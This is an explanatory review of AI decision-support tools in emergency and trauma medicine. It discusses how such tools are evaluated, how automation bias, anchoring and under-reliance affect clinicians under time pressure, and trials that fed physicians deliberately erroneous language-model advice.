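# AI decision support for clinicians in time-critical medicine

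## Time-critical decisions and the software that supports them

AI decision support in time-critical medicine is software that gives a clinician information, an estimate or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Clinicians use it mainly in emergency departments, ambulances and trauma bays (hospital rooms for receiving badly injured people). Some of this software follows rules that experts wrote from treatment guidelines, while newer systems learn patterns from patient records, scans or text. Clinicians use both kinds to triage arriving patients (sort them by how urgently they need care), work through a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings) and choose treatment.

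A decision is time-critical when waiting for more information or reflection can itself harm the patient. A family doctor who is unsure about a lump can order a scan and think again next week. A trauma doctor who suspects internal bleeding often cannot wait for a scan to settle the question, because it takes minutes the patient may not have. Emergency physicians also decide quickly about sprained ankles, but those decisions are not time-critical, because waiting ten more minutes would do the patient very little harm. The definition matters for software because reading and checking its output adds to the delay.

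### Where the pressure comes from

Some of the time pressure comes from the patient's condition, and better staffing does not remove it. In haemorrhagic shock, where blood loss starves the organs of oxygen, mortality remains near 25% even among young and otherwise healthy patients, according to *Early Prediction of Massive Transfusion for Patients With Traumatic Hemorrhage*, and late delivery of blood is associated with more deaths.

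Crowding is different because the pressure comes from everyone else in the department. *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* (Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf, 2026) links it to delays in assessment and treatment and to poorer outcomes. In *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025), Kerstin de Wit, a Canadian professor of emergency medicine, says that a lack of beds pushes consultations into hallways, where doctors cannot always examine patients fully. Doctors who are short of time may miss signs that a patient in the hallway is unstable.

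Time-and-motion studies cited in *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* found that emergency physicians were interrupted between 9.7 and 11.1 times an hour, or roughly once every six minutes. There is less evidence than one would expect that these interruptions cause errors. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments that found no such effect. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and found links to heavier workload and poorer awareness of the situation, but only one study examined task errors directly, and the review could not establish that distraction causes patient harm. Some interruptions also give clinicians information they need, such as that a patient's blood pressure is falling.

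These pressures call for different kinds of help. A good summary of a patient's chart saves time in a crowded department. An alert may help staff notice that a patient is deteriorating, but it also adds another interruption.

### A trauma resuscitation, from the call to the transfusion

When an ambulance crew is bringing a motorcyclist to a trauma centre, the first decision comes when the crew phones ahead, before anyone in the hospital has seen him. MedPath's *Prospective Validation of the SHOCKMATRIX Hemorrhage Predictive Model* describes a study, ShockMatrix, that makes use of this call. The trauma leader who takes the call records a prediction about severe bleeding on a smartphone, and an algorithm calculates its own prediction from ten inputs.

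Once he arrives, the team follows Advanced Trauma Life Support (ATLS), a protocol with a fixed order: airway, breathing, circulation, disability (the state of the nervous system) and exposure (undressing the patient to look for hidden injuries). The order reflects the adage "treat first what kills first", quoted in *The effect of a clock's presence on trauma resuscitation times*. In practice, several people work at once. One checks the airway and gives oxygen while another puts in a drip and a third passes an ultrasound probe over the abdomen.

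Suppose that a patient's first readings show low blood pressure and a racing heart. Internal bleeding is the most likely explanation, but air trapped under pressure in the chest can produce the same readings, and so can blood squeezing the heart from outside. Bleeding needs a transfusion, trapped air needs a needle or drain, and blood around the heart needs a procedure to relieve the pressure. Further findings then arrive one at a time. Equal breath sounds on both sides make trapped air less likely. An ultrasound shows fluid in the abdomen, which favours bleeding. The patient's blood pressure rises after they are given some fluid, then falls again. Each finding changes the probability of each explanation while the team is already treating the patient.

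During these minutes, the leader must decide whether to activate the massive transfusion protocol, a standing arrangement for the blood bank to send large quantities of blood at once. According to *Early Prediction of Massive Transfusion*, activating it needlessly wastes scarce blood and the blood bank's time, while activating it late leaves a bleeding patient without treatment. The paper also reports that clinicians relying on clinical impression alone miss up to 30% of patients who need a massive transfusion.

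Fitzgerald, Cameron and colleagues (2011) reported in *Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support* that the trauma team they studied faced a critical decision every 72 seconds during the first 30 minutes, or about 25 decisions. At that speed, experienced teams leave out steps they know well. *Decision support by machine learning systems for acute management* cites protocol compliance of only 53% in established trauma centres, and attributes management errors to time pressure, inexperience, reliance on memory, multitasking and poor coordination. Much of the case for decision support in trauma rests on errors of this kind, which a reminder might be enough to prevent.

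### Fast recognition and slower reasoning

Clinicians keep up with this pace mostly by recognising what they see. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) explains this skill through situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A paramedic who has attended hundreds of collapses can match a new one against many familiar patterns. Psychologists call the result recognition-primed decision making. The expert recognises the situation, thinks of a course of action, and quickly checks whether it would work here, rather than comparing a list of options. On this account, experts and novices decide by much the same process, but experts build a richer and more accurate picture sooner.

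Such shortcuts, or heuristics, work because similar emergencies recur and a few cues carry most of the information. They fail when a dangerous condition looks like a harmless one. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can cause little more than fatigue, so the first diagnosis that comes to mind may be wrong. Anchoring, or adjusting too little from a first answer, then makes the mistake harder to correct. Stress narrows clinicians' thinking further. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still completed their well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse.

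Clinicians switch to step-by-step reasoning once the immediate threats to life are under control and they have a working diagnosis to test. They consider what else could explain the findings, order a test to distinguish between the possibilities, and revise the diagnosis. Born, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, used this shift to explain why studies of hospital software contradict each other. They coded 83 studies by whether the software provided information before or after the physician had reached a working diagnosis, and by whether the information appeared automatically or the physician had to look it up.

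Before diagnosis, only 6 of 18 studies of unrequested alerts found a benefit, compared with 8 of 9 studies of tools that physicians consulted when they chose to. Alerts did far better after diagnosis. Of 17 systems that questioned an imaging order, 16 improved at least one measure, as did all 11 that prompted a change of drug or dose. Born and colleagues think the early alerts did worse because physicians who are still forming a first impression are overloaded and have no attention left for an unrequested message. This is plausible, and it fits their observation that the successful early alerts for guideline adherence each called for a single action. But these counts give small and large studies equal weight. The early alerts also had harder targets, including mortality and length of stay, while many of the later ones only had to change an order.

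### What the software puts in front of the clinician

Clinicians at the bedside will find it more useful to sort medical AI by what it shows on the screen than by technique, because what they see determines how much thinking they still have to do. Engineers usually sort it by technique, into language models, predictive models, computer vision and so on.

A risk alert is a message that a patient may have, or may soon develop, a particular condition. De Wit developed PE Nudge, which uses symptoms, vital signs and medical history to flag possible pulmonary embolism. She has validated it on past charts, but when Glauser interviewed her in 2025, no hospital had yet committed the technical staff to connect it to live records.

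A triage score ranks patients by urgency without identifying the cause. In *A Machine Learning Trauma Triage Model for Critical Care Transport*, Weidman, Malakouti and colleagues (2025) used continuous monitor signals from 2,809 patients to predict, for each two-minute stretch of a journey, whether the crew would perform a life-saving intervention such as a transfusion or securing the airway. The model still performed well when it used signals from up to 15 minutes earlier, which is enough time to prepare equipment or warn the hospital.

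An image flag marks a scan that needs attention soon. ASIST-TBI, a tool from Toronto, uses imaging files to help emergency physicians identify which patients with brain injuries need an urgent neurosurgical consultation. Glauser reports that in an earlier study the tool predicted who would require surgery as well as neurosurgeons did, and that its developers were about to validate it in 12 Ontario hospitals.

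A display of findings gathers what is known about the patient and highlights what matters, without recommending an action. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested such displays in simulated trauma cases, with and without advice. Alister Martin, an emergency physician in Boston, told Glauser that he would prefer a tool like this to a machine that suggests diagnoses. When an ambulance crew brings in a patient, he has about three minutes to catch up on the chart before he must start making decisions.

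TraumaFlow, a tablet program, applies a German guideline and ATLS principles to what the user enters and recommends the next step. Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues tested it in 30 real trauma cases in Leipzig (*Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, 2026). An observer recorded 74 prompts that concerned something the team had not yet done or conflicted with what it was doing. The team acted on 37% of them, most often by placing two intravenous lines or checking tetanus immunisation. It neither carried out nor discussed 47%, and the remaining 16% did not suit the patient, such as advice to immobilise the neck when nothing suggested a neck injury. The most common omission was tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in ten patients who might have qualified for it. The study cannot show whether those ten omissions were oversights or sound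 judgements.

Free-text answers come from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and reply in ordinary language. One such tool, OpenEvidence, bases its replies on peer-reviewed literature and links to its sources. Hashim Kareemi, an emergency physician in Vancouver, told Glauser that he used it for a patient whose skin had swollen while they were taking a certain drug. The reply listed alternatives, doses and the risk that the swelling would return. Kareemi advises colleagues to open the links before relying on an answer. Checking sources this way is reasonable when changing a medication, but would probably be impractical during the motorcyclist's resuscitation.

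### How developers and hospitals test it

Evidence about such tools comes in stages, and a good result at one stage says surprisingly little about the next.

The easiest way to test a model is to run it on past records. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a test can also measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, and can reveal that a model fails at a second hospital or in one group of patients. It cannot show how anyone would respond to the output. The records can also mislead. AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) describes a model that predicts which trauma patients will need blood, and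 reports the developers' warning that transfusions in trauma registries reflect clinical judgement and local practice. A model trained on these records therefore learns partly to predict which patients doctors chose to transfuse, not only which patients needed blood.

In vignette studies, clinicians decide on written, filmed or simulated cases. Researchers can give everyone the same patient, deliberately include wrong advice and count who follows it, which no ethics committee would allow with a real patient. This makes vignettes the best way to study automation bias, the habit of following wrong automated advice or missing problems the software did not flag. However, they do not reproduce a crowded department, and no patient's outcome depends on the answer. Results can differ between simulation and real care. TraumaFlow lowered stress in earlier simulations, but in the Leipzig trauma bay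 workload scores were practically the same with it (35.0 out of 100) as without it (34.7).

In a silent trial, the model runs on data from patients currently receiving care, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. One British evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, began this way so that software errors could not affect care. A silent trial can reveal that data arrive late or incomplete, or that current patients differ from those in the training records. Measuring the delay is vital in time-critical work, since an accurate warning is useless if it appears after the decision. But because the output is hidden, the trial cannot show whether clinicians would over-trust it or ignore it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) also notes that silent trials vary widely in terminology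 and reporting and have no formal guidance.

In early live evaluation, a small number of clinicians see the system's output while they care for patients. The reporting guideline for this stage is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues developed with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors (how people actually work with the system) and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. The items include the intended users, the system's place in the care pathway and the main safety endpoints. Because DECIDE-AI covers what a study should report, a paper can satisfy every item and still describe an unsafe tool.

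Studies at this stage can reveal unforeseen hazards, but they are usually too small to show much about outcomes. In *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction*, Marsden, Perkins and colleagues (2025) compared how well a model and 51 expert clinicians on two English air ambulances predicted which injured patients would develop a dangerous failure of blood clotting. The model's AUC was 0.87 and the clinicians' was 0.83, a difference that chance could easily explain, although the model's probabilities were better calibrated. Only 26 of the 135 patients developed the condition, so the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

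A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or hospitals by chance to care with or without the tool, and is the best way to learn whether the tool itself makes a difference. Fitzgerald and colleagues ran one on rule-based prompts for trauma teams. Errors fell from 2.30 per patient in the concurrent control group to 2.13 with the prompts, or about one fewer error for every six patients, and complications from shock management also fell. The result is encouraging, but the trial counted any departure from trauma care algorithms as an error, and the prompts displayed algorithms of that kind. The fall in errors therefore partly reflects people following a protocol more closely when a screen shows it to them.

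HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an analysis which found that only three of 1,357 US-authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found positive primary results in 70 of 86 published trials, which may mean that disappointing trials often go unpublished.

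Even a sound randomised trial provides little evidence about rare harms. If none of the 435 patients in Fitzgerald's prompted group had been seriously harmed by a prompt, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.7%, or one patient in 145, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of patients. At that rate, a busy trauma centre would see several such harms a year. For that reason, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which sets out a similar sequence of tests for heart drugs, adds a stage after the randomised trial in which routine use is monitored for safety events and for models whose accuracy drifts as patients and practice change.

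## Anchoring, over-reliance and ignored advice

Software that is usually right can still make a clinician less accurate. She may accept its mistakes, ignore its correct answers, or stop looking for conditions it does not cover. These errors need different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because all can lead to the same wrong treatment.

### Telling the errors apart

Anchoring means staying too close to a first answer. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that it happens even when that answer is an irrelevant number. In a hospital, the anchor may be the software's answer or the clinician's own first impression.

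Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Under-reliance means rejecting, or never consulting, advice that would have improved the decision. It does not include rejecting wrong advice or dismissing a correct reminder about something the team has already done.

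Suppose the motorcyclist's low blood pressure and racing heart come from air trapped in his chest. If the trauma leader suspects this but gives blood because the software recommends a transfusion, she has made an error of commission. If the software checks only for bleeding, and she takes the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, she has made an error of omission. If she suspects bleeding and dismisses a correct suggestion of trapped air, that is under-reliance. Anchoring, which means staying too close to one answer, can contribute to the error of commission when that answer is the software's and to under-reliance when it is her own.

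A case is harder to classify when the leader wrongly settles on bleeding before she looks at the screen, and the software makes the same mistake and recommends a transfusion. Her agreement with wrong advice looks like an error of commission, but she had already anchored on her own diagnosis and would have given the blood anyway. The software may still have done some harm, because its agreement may have kept her from doubting her diagnosis when the first unit of blood made no difference.

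Whether advice caused an error depends on what the same clinician would have done for the same patient without it, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can compare randomly assigned groups with and without the advice, or ask each clinician for an answer under both conditions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) collected both answers and counted automation bias only where an expert abandoned a correct answer for the software's wrong one. This count leaves out clinicians who were already wrong, along with any harm from false reassurance. Counting every agreement with wrong advice would overstate the software's effect, because it would include mistakes that clinicians would have made alone.

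### How accurate the advice has to be

A short formula shows when imperfect advice helps on average. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *p1* be the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right, and *p0* her accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

team accuracy = *a* · *p1* + (1 − *a*) · *p0*

A hypothetical emergency doctor working alone finds the cause of shock in 75% of patients. With AI software, she finds it in 92% of cases when the software is right and in 35% when the software is wrong. If the software is right in a fraction *a* of cases, her overall accuracy with it is 0.35 + 0.57*a*. She would therefore do better without it if its accuracy were below about 70%.

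The threshold is this high because wrong advice lowers her accuracy more than correct advice raises it. If she would have been right 75% of the time without advice, both on cases the software gets right and on cases it gets wrong, correct advice adds 17 percentage points and wrong advice takes away 40. The software must therefore be right about 2.4 times for each time it is wrong before its advice helps her overall.

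| AI alone | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 69% |
| 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 78% |
| 80% | 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 75% | 86% |

The bottom row shows what the doctor loses by under-relying on the AI. When the AI is right 90% of the time, she does much better with it than without it, but she would do better still by always following it. With these numbers, the doctor and the AI together beat both the doctor alone and the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is between about 70% and 81%, and never by more than three points. If the doctor caught more of the AI's mistakes, raising *p0* from 0.35 to 0.60, the AI would help whenever it was right more than about 47% of the time.

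Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of 50 physicians, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources. Some of those physicians may have rejected good answers and others may have asked the model poor questions, but the scores do not show how often each happened.

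A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, provides real values for *p1* and *p0*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. By the formula, the very experienced readers would lead the inexperienced ones by about five percentage points with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and by nearly ten with one that is right 70% of the time, as in the main part of the experiment.

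The formula treats *p1* and *p0* as fixed, but they probably depend on how much clinicians trust the tool. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions so that the software would seem credible. Hospital staff who use a good tool for several months gain similar trust in it and may check it less. *p0* could then fall even as the software improves. The formula also weights all errors equally and leaves out the time clinicians spend on the screen.

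### Whether time pressure increases over-reliance

People in a hurry seem likely to lean more on a machine. In one psychological account, people start from an anchor, such as the machine's advice, and adjust away from it until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Each adjustment takes effort and time, so someone with less time stops sooner. On this view, adjusting too little is a reasonable trade of accuracy for speed.

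Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) model anchoring mathematically in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They start with Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. For a choice between two diagnoses, the rule multiplies three ratios: the odds before the examination, how strongly the findings favour one diagnosis, and how strongly the AI's output favours it. They then raise each ratio to a power that represents bias. A power of 1 gives a ratio its proper weight. A power above 1 on the AI's ratio represents anchoring on the AI, while a power above 1 on the prior odds represents confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes.

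Suppose the trauma leader starts with even odds between bleeding and trapped air. Her examination favours trapped air by three to one, and the AI's output favours bleeding by two to one. If she weighs both properly, the odds of bleeding are 1 × 1/3 × 2, or two to three, and she correctly judges trapped air more likely. If she anchors on the AI with a power of 2, she squares the odds from its output, so two to one counts as four to one. The same findings then put the odds of bleeding at four to three, and she decides to give blood.

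Rastogi and colleagues tested whether having more time reduces anchoring. They asked paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict students' performance, and the workers could see an AI's prediction from the start. When they had more time, they moved further away from the AI's wrong predictions. According to Rosbach and colleagues, participants who knew something about the task were also better at this.

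In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time on cases where the AI had low confidence. Overall accuracy was roughly the same as when they divided the time in other ways, but participants who could see the AI's confidence became better at rejecting wrong, low-confidence predictions. A resuscitation team cannot add minutes to a case, but it could use the few seconds it has to check the outputs that the software marks as uncertain. This would not help with mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

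In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants worked on spatial reasoning and counting tasks and saw the AI's suggestion only after giving their own answer. They generally stuck to their first answers, and time pressure while they weighed the suggestion made them less likely to follow it.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* explains both results by suggesting that people with little time stay close to whatever came first, whether that was the AI's prediction or their own answer. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing two experiments that used different tasks, and neither was designed to test it. The paper also points out that its participants were not experts in the tasks. The participants in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues,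 2023), which compared advice given before and after a first answer, were not experts either. An emergency physician with years of practice at making fast decisions might resist a bad anchor better than someone counting objects for a small payment.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 medical experts who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

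Rosbach and colleagues measured the AI's influence by adapting a standard measure called the weight of advice, which divides how far a person moves from their first estimate by the distance between that estimate and the advice. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the expert ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it, and the adapted version cannot fall outside this range. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small increase that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.017).

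Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown. In each condition, 19 of the experts' 280 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%) moved from the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. Under the countdown, the final answers in these cases missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more common. But with only 19 mistakes in each condition and wide variation among them, the difference in size could easily be due to chance.

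Their results also depend on the choice of measure. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. The threshold helps determine whether a sample contains enough tumour for reliable genetic testing. An AI can therefore improve estimates on average and still do more harm than good when a treatment decision depends on a cut-off.

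The higher weight of advice is also weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 0.5 is often sensible when the advice is independent of one's own estimate, though people usually give other people's advice only about 0.3. The experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown, so giving the AI somewhat more weight was reasonable. The adapted measure also ignores the direction in which people change their estimates. An expert who said 40% in the first round and 35% in the second would score 0.17 for reliance on an AI estimate of 60%, despite moving away from it. Hurried estimates vary more, and this alone could raise the score.

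A separate regression analysis, which does account for direction, found a similar shift. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The experts also moved towards the AI, although less strongly, when its estimate was worse than their own. This is better evidence of over-reliance than the average weight. Time pressure probably increased the AI's influence in this experiment, but only modestly.

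The experiment's conditions still differ greatly from those in a trauma bay. A pathologist's time pressure usually comes from a backlog of specimens, and no patient deteriorates while she estimates a percentage. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because the AI always supplied an estimate. These errors may matter more in an emergency, since a tool that monitors for one condition will not flag many others.

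### When busy clinicians ignore advice

Other evidence suggests that pressure makes clinicians reject advice. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Huigang Liang and Yajiong Xue for the claim that physicians under heavy mental load are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice to preserve their autonomy, sometimes at the patient's expense. *SimClinician* itself used computer simulations of psychologists, so it cannot confirm how real clinicians behave. Hou and colleagues interviewed ambulance crews, and their review of earlier research also reports that stress can lead people to reject correct solutions and that emergency staff often disregard tools they find cumbersome or do not trust.

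Earlier experiments on how time pressure affects reliance on automation have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time constraints and another in which they relied on it less in time-critical situations. Reliance may also depend on profession. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

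These findings are easier to reconcile if people under pressure choose whatever takes the least effort. Accepting advice and ignoring it are both quicker and easier than checking it. Accepting is easiest when the AI's answer is already on the screen and the clinician has no view of her own, but if she has already made up her mind, or the advice would interrupt a procedure, it is easiest to carry on. This would explain why Cao's participants kept their own answers and why Rastogi's stayed close to the AI's. It could also account for some of the TraumaFlow prompts that the Leipzig teams passed over. But nobody has yet tested this explanation with emergency clinicians by varying both the order of advice and the time available.

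Under-reliance is also harder to measure than over-reliance. To count it in real care, a researcher must know that the rejected advice was right, that the clinician did not already know it, and that following it in time would have helped the patient. Counting rejected advice also misses clinicians who were too busy to open the tool.

### Two trials with erroneous language-model advice

The most direct evidence about language models comes from two randomised trials that Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran with physicians in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the first, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could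 consult conventional sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

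The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free advice chose the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with some flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was still correct. If each error affected only the case it appeared in, the formula gives a *p1* of about 0.91 and a *p0* of about 0.62 for the leading diagnosis. With an AI that was wrong in one case in ten, physicians would choose the right diagnosis about 88% of the time, only three points below the error-free group. But for a patient whose case the AI got wrong, the chance of a correct diagnosis would fall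 by nearly 30 points.

The trial shows that wrong advice could still mislead physicians after training. It cannot show whether training helped, because everyone had received it. It also had no group without AI, so we can't calculate how accurate ChatGPT would need to be to do more good than harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy to below the baseline. Incorrect support therefore led some participants away from correct answers they would otherwise have given.

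Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a possible remedy in a trial of 72 physicians with AI training, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. The physicians again assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for both groups contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also received a nudge, a cue meant to steer attention without restricting choices.

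The nudge had two parts. One showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations from the start. The other gave each recommendation a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

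This result is promising for time-critical work because a clinician can take in a colour almost instantly. Cognitive forcing, such as asking her to commit to an answer before she sees the advice, takes longer, and explanations give her more to read. But the lower end of the confidence interval shows that the true benefit could be small, and it is unclear from the trial which part of the nudge was responsible.

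The deliberate errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would in practice. Researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so three other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes and could often mark them down. Models may share more of the errors they make on their own, because they learn from much of the same text. When a rare disease looks like a common one, for example, all of them may choose the common one. The light would then be green for a wrong recommendation, and a clinician who had learned to trust it might be worse off than one who had never seen it. A red light on correct advice would encourage under-reliance instead. Testing the light on errors that models make on their own would show how often either happens.

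### How far these findings apply to emergencies

Neither of Qazi's trials recreated an emergency. In the first, physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The trauma team that Fitzgerald and colleagues studied would have faced about ten critical decisions in that time. Qazi's physicians could also consult other sources and had no patient waiting, but they still made more mistakes when the advice was wrong. The trial therefore shows that automation bias does not depend on extreme time pressure.

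The effect could be larger or smaller in a resuscitation. Clinicians there have less time to compare the advice with other sources, which could increase the effect. But they can examine the patient, colleagues can object, and a treatment that fails gives them a reason to reconsider. They may also follow a practised protocol and never consult a language model.

Study cases also differ from real emergencies. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, not support during a live consultation. The writer of a case has already chosen which findings to include, but in an emergency the clinician has to gather them, and an early suggestion from the software may influence which questions she asks and which tests she orders. Cases that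 supply all the findings at once cannot capture this effect, so anchoring could do more harm in practice than in these studies.

The error rate is also artificial. Physicians who received wrong advice in half of their cases had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong. Users of a tool that is wrong once in fifty cases have little reason to suspect it, so they might accept a larger share of its errors, though they would see far fewer.

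There is less real-world evidence, and it is less alarming. Researchers looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes, and *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This counts against wholesale copying. But a comparison of notes across a whole trial could easily miss the occasional patient for whom a doctor accepted a serious mistake, and specialists seeing referred patients have more time than a trauma team.

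How easily a clinician can check the advice may matter as much as how much time she has. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Some emergency advice is quick to verify. For example, a team leader who reads that a patient may have air trapped in his chest can listen to both sides within seconds. But no examination can confirm on the spot a prediction that he will need a massive transfusion. By the time the bleeding confirms it, the best moment to order the blood has passed.

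## Recommendations or information, and when to show them

A trauma leader cannot check a prediction of massive transfusion at the bedside, so how the software presents it matters a great deal. The software could recommend a transfusion, or it could highlight the falling blood pressure, rapid heart rate and fluid in the abdomen and leave the conclusion to her. This second approach is called information synthesis. Designers must also choose whether to show her the output before or after she has formed her own view.

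### Naming the action or organising the findings

The best argument for a recommendation is that clinicians can read it in a second and don't have to interpret it. Before building the displays tested in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Angela Mastrianni and her colleagues surveyed 19 physicians at a children's hospital in Washington. Seventeen wanted the software to state which interventions it recommended, more than wanted any other item on the list. In later interviews with nine emergency physicians, some found a risk level hard to use on its own. One said that if they were shown "medium risk", they would still be asking "is it recommended, or is it not?" Recommendations also suit steps the team has forgotten, because the team only needs to hear the name of the step.

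In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue for information synthesis. They attribute most diagnostic errors to doctors putting information together badly under time pressure and uncertainty, and few to a lack of medical knowledge. Software that gives a finished conclusion competes with the doctor's judgement without improving it. They give the example of two patients whose readings are identical at one moment, although one is deteriorating and the other is recovering. A model that uses only that moment's readings makes the same prediction for both, while a doctor who can see how the readings have changed will tell the two apart.

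Recommendations may also be least reliable in the cases where experts most want them. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, point out that conventional tools tend to be most accurate in straightforward cases, which experts can already handle. They propose building screens from separate cues, such as an unusual feature of the case, what other doctors did for similar patients, or a suggested plan. They interviewed and observed six intensive care teams, then listened to 25 physicians think aloud about patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Some cues helped the physicians resolve a contradiction, for example, while others led them to consider an alternative. Physicians valued cues that fitted the decision they were making and added to what they knew. The study did not measure whether the cues led to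 better decisions.

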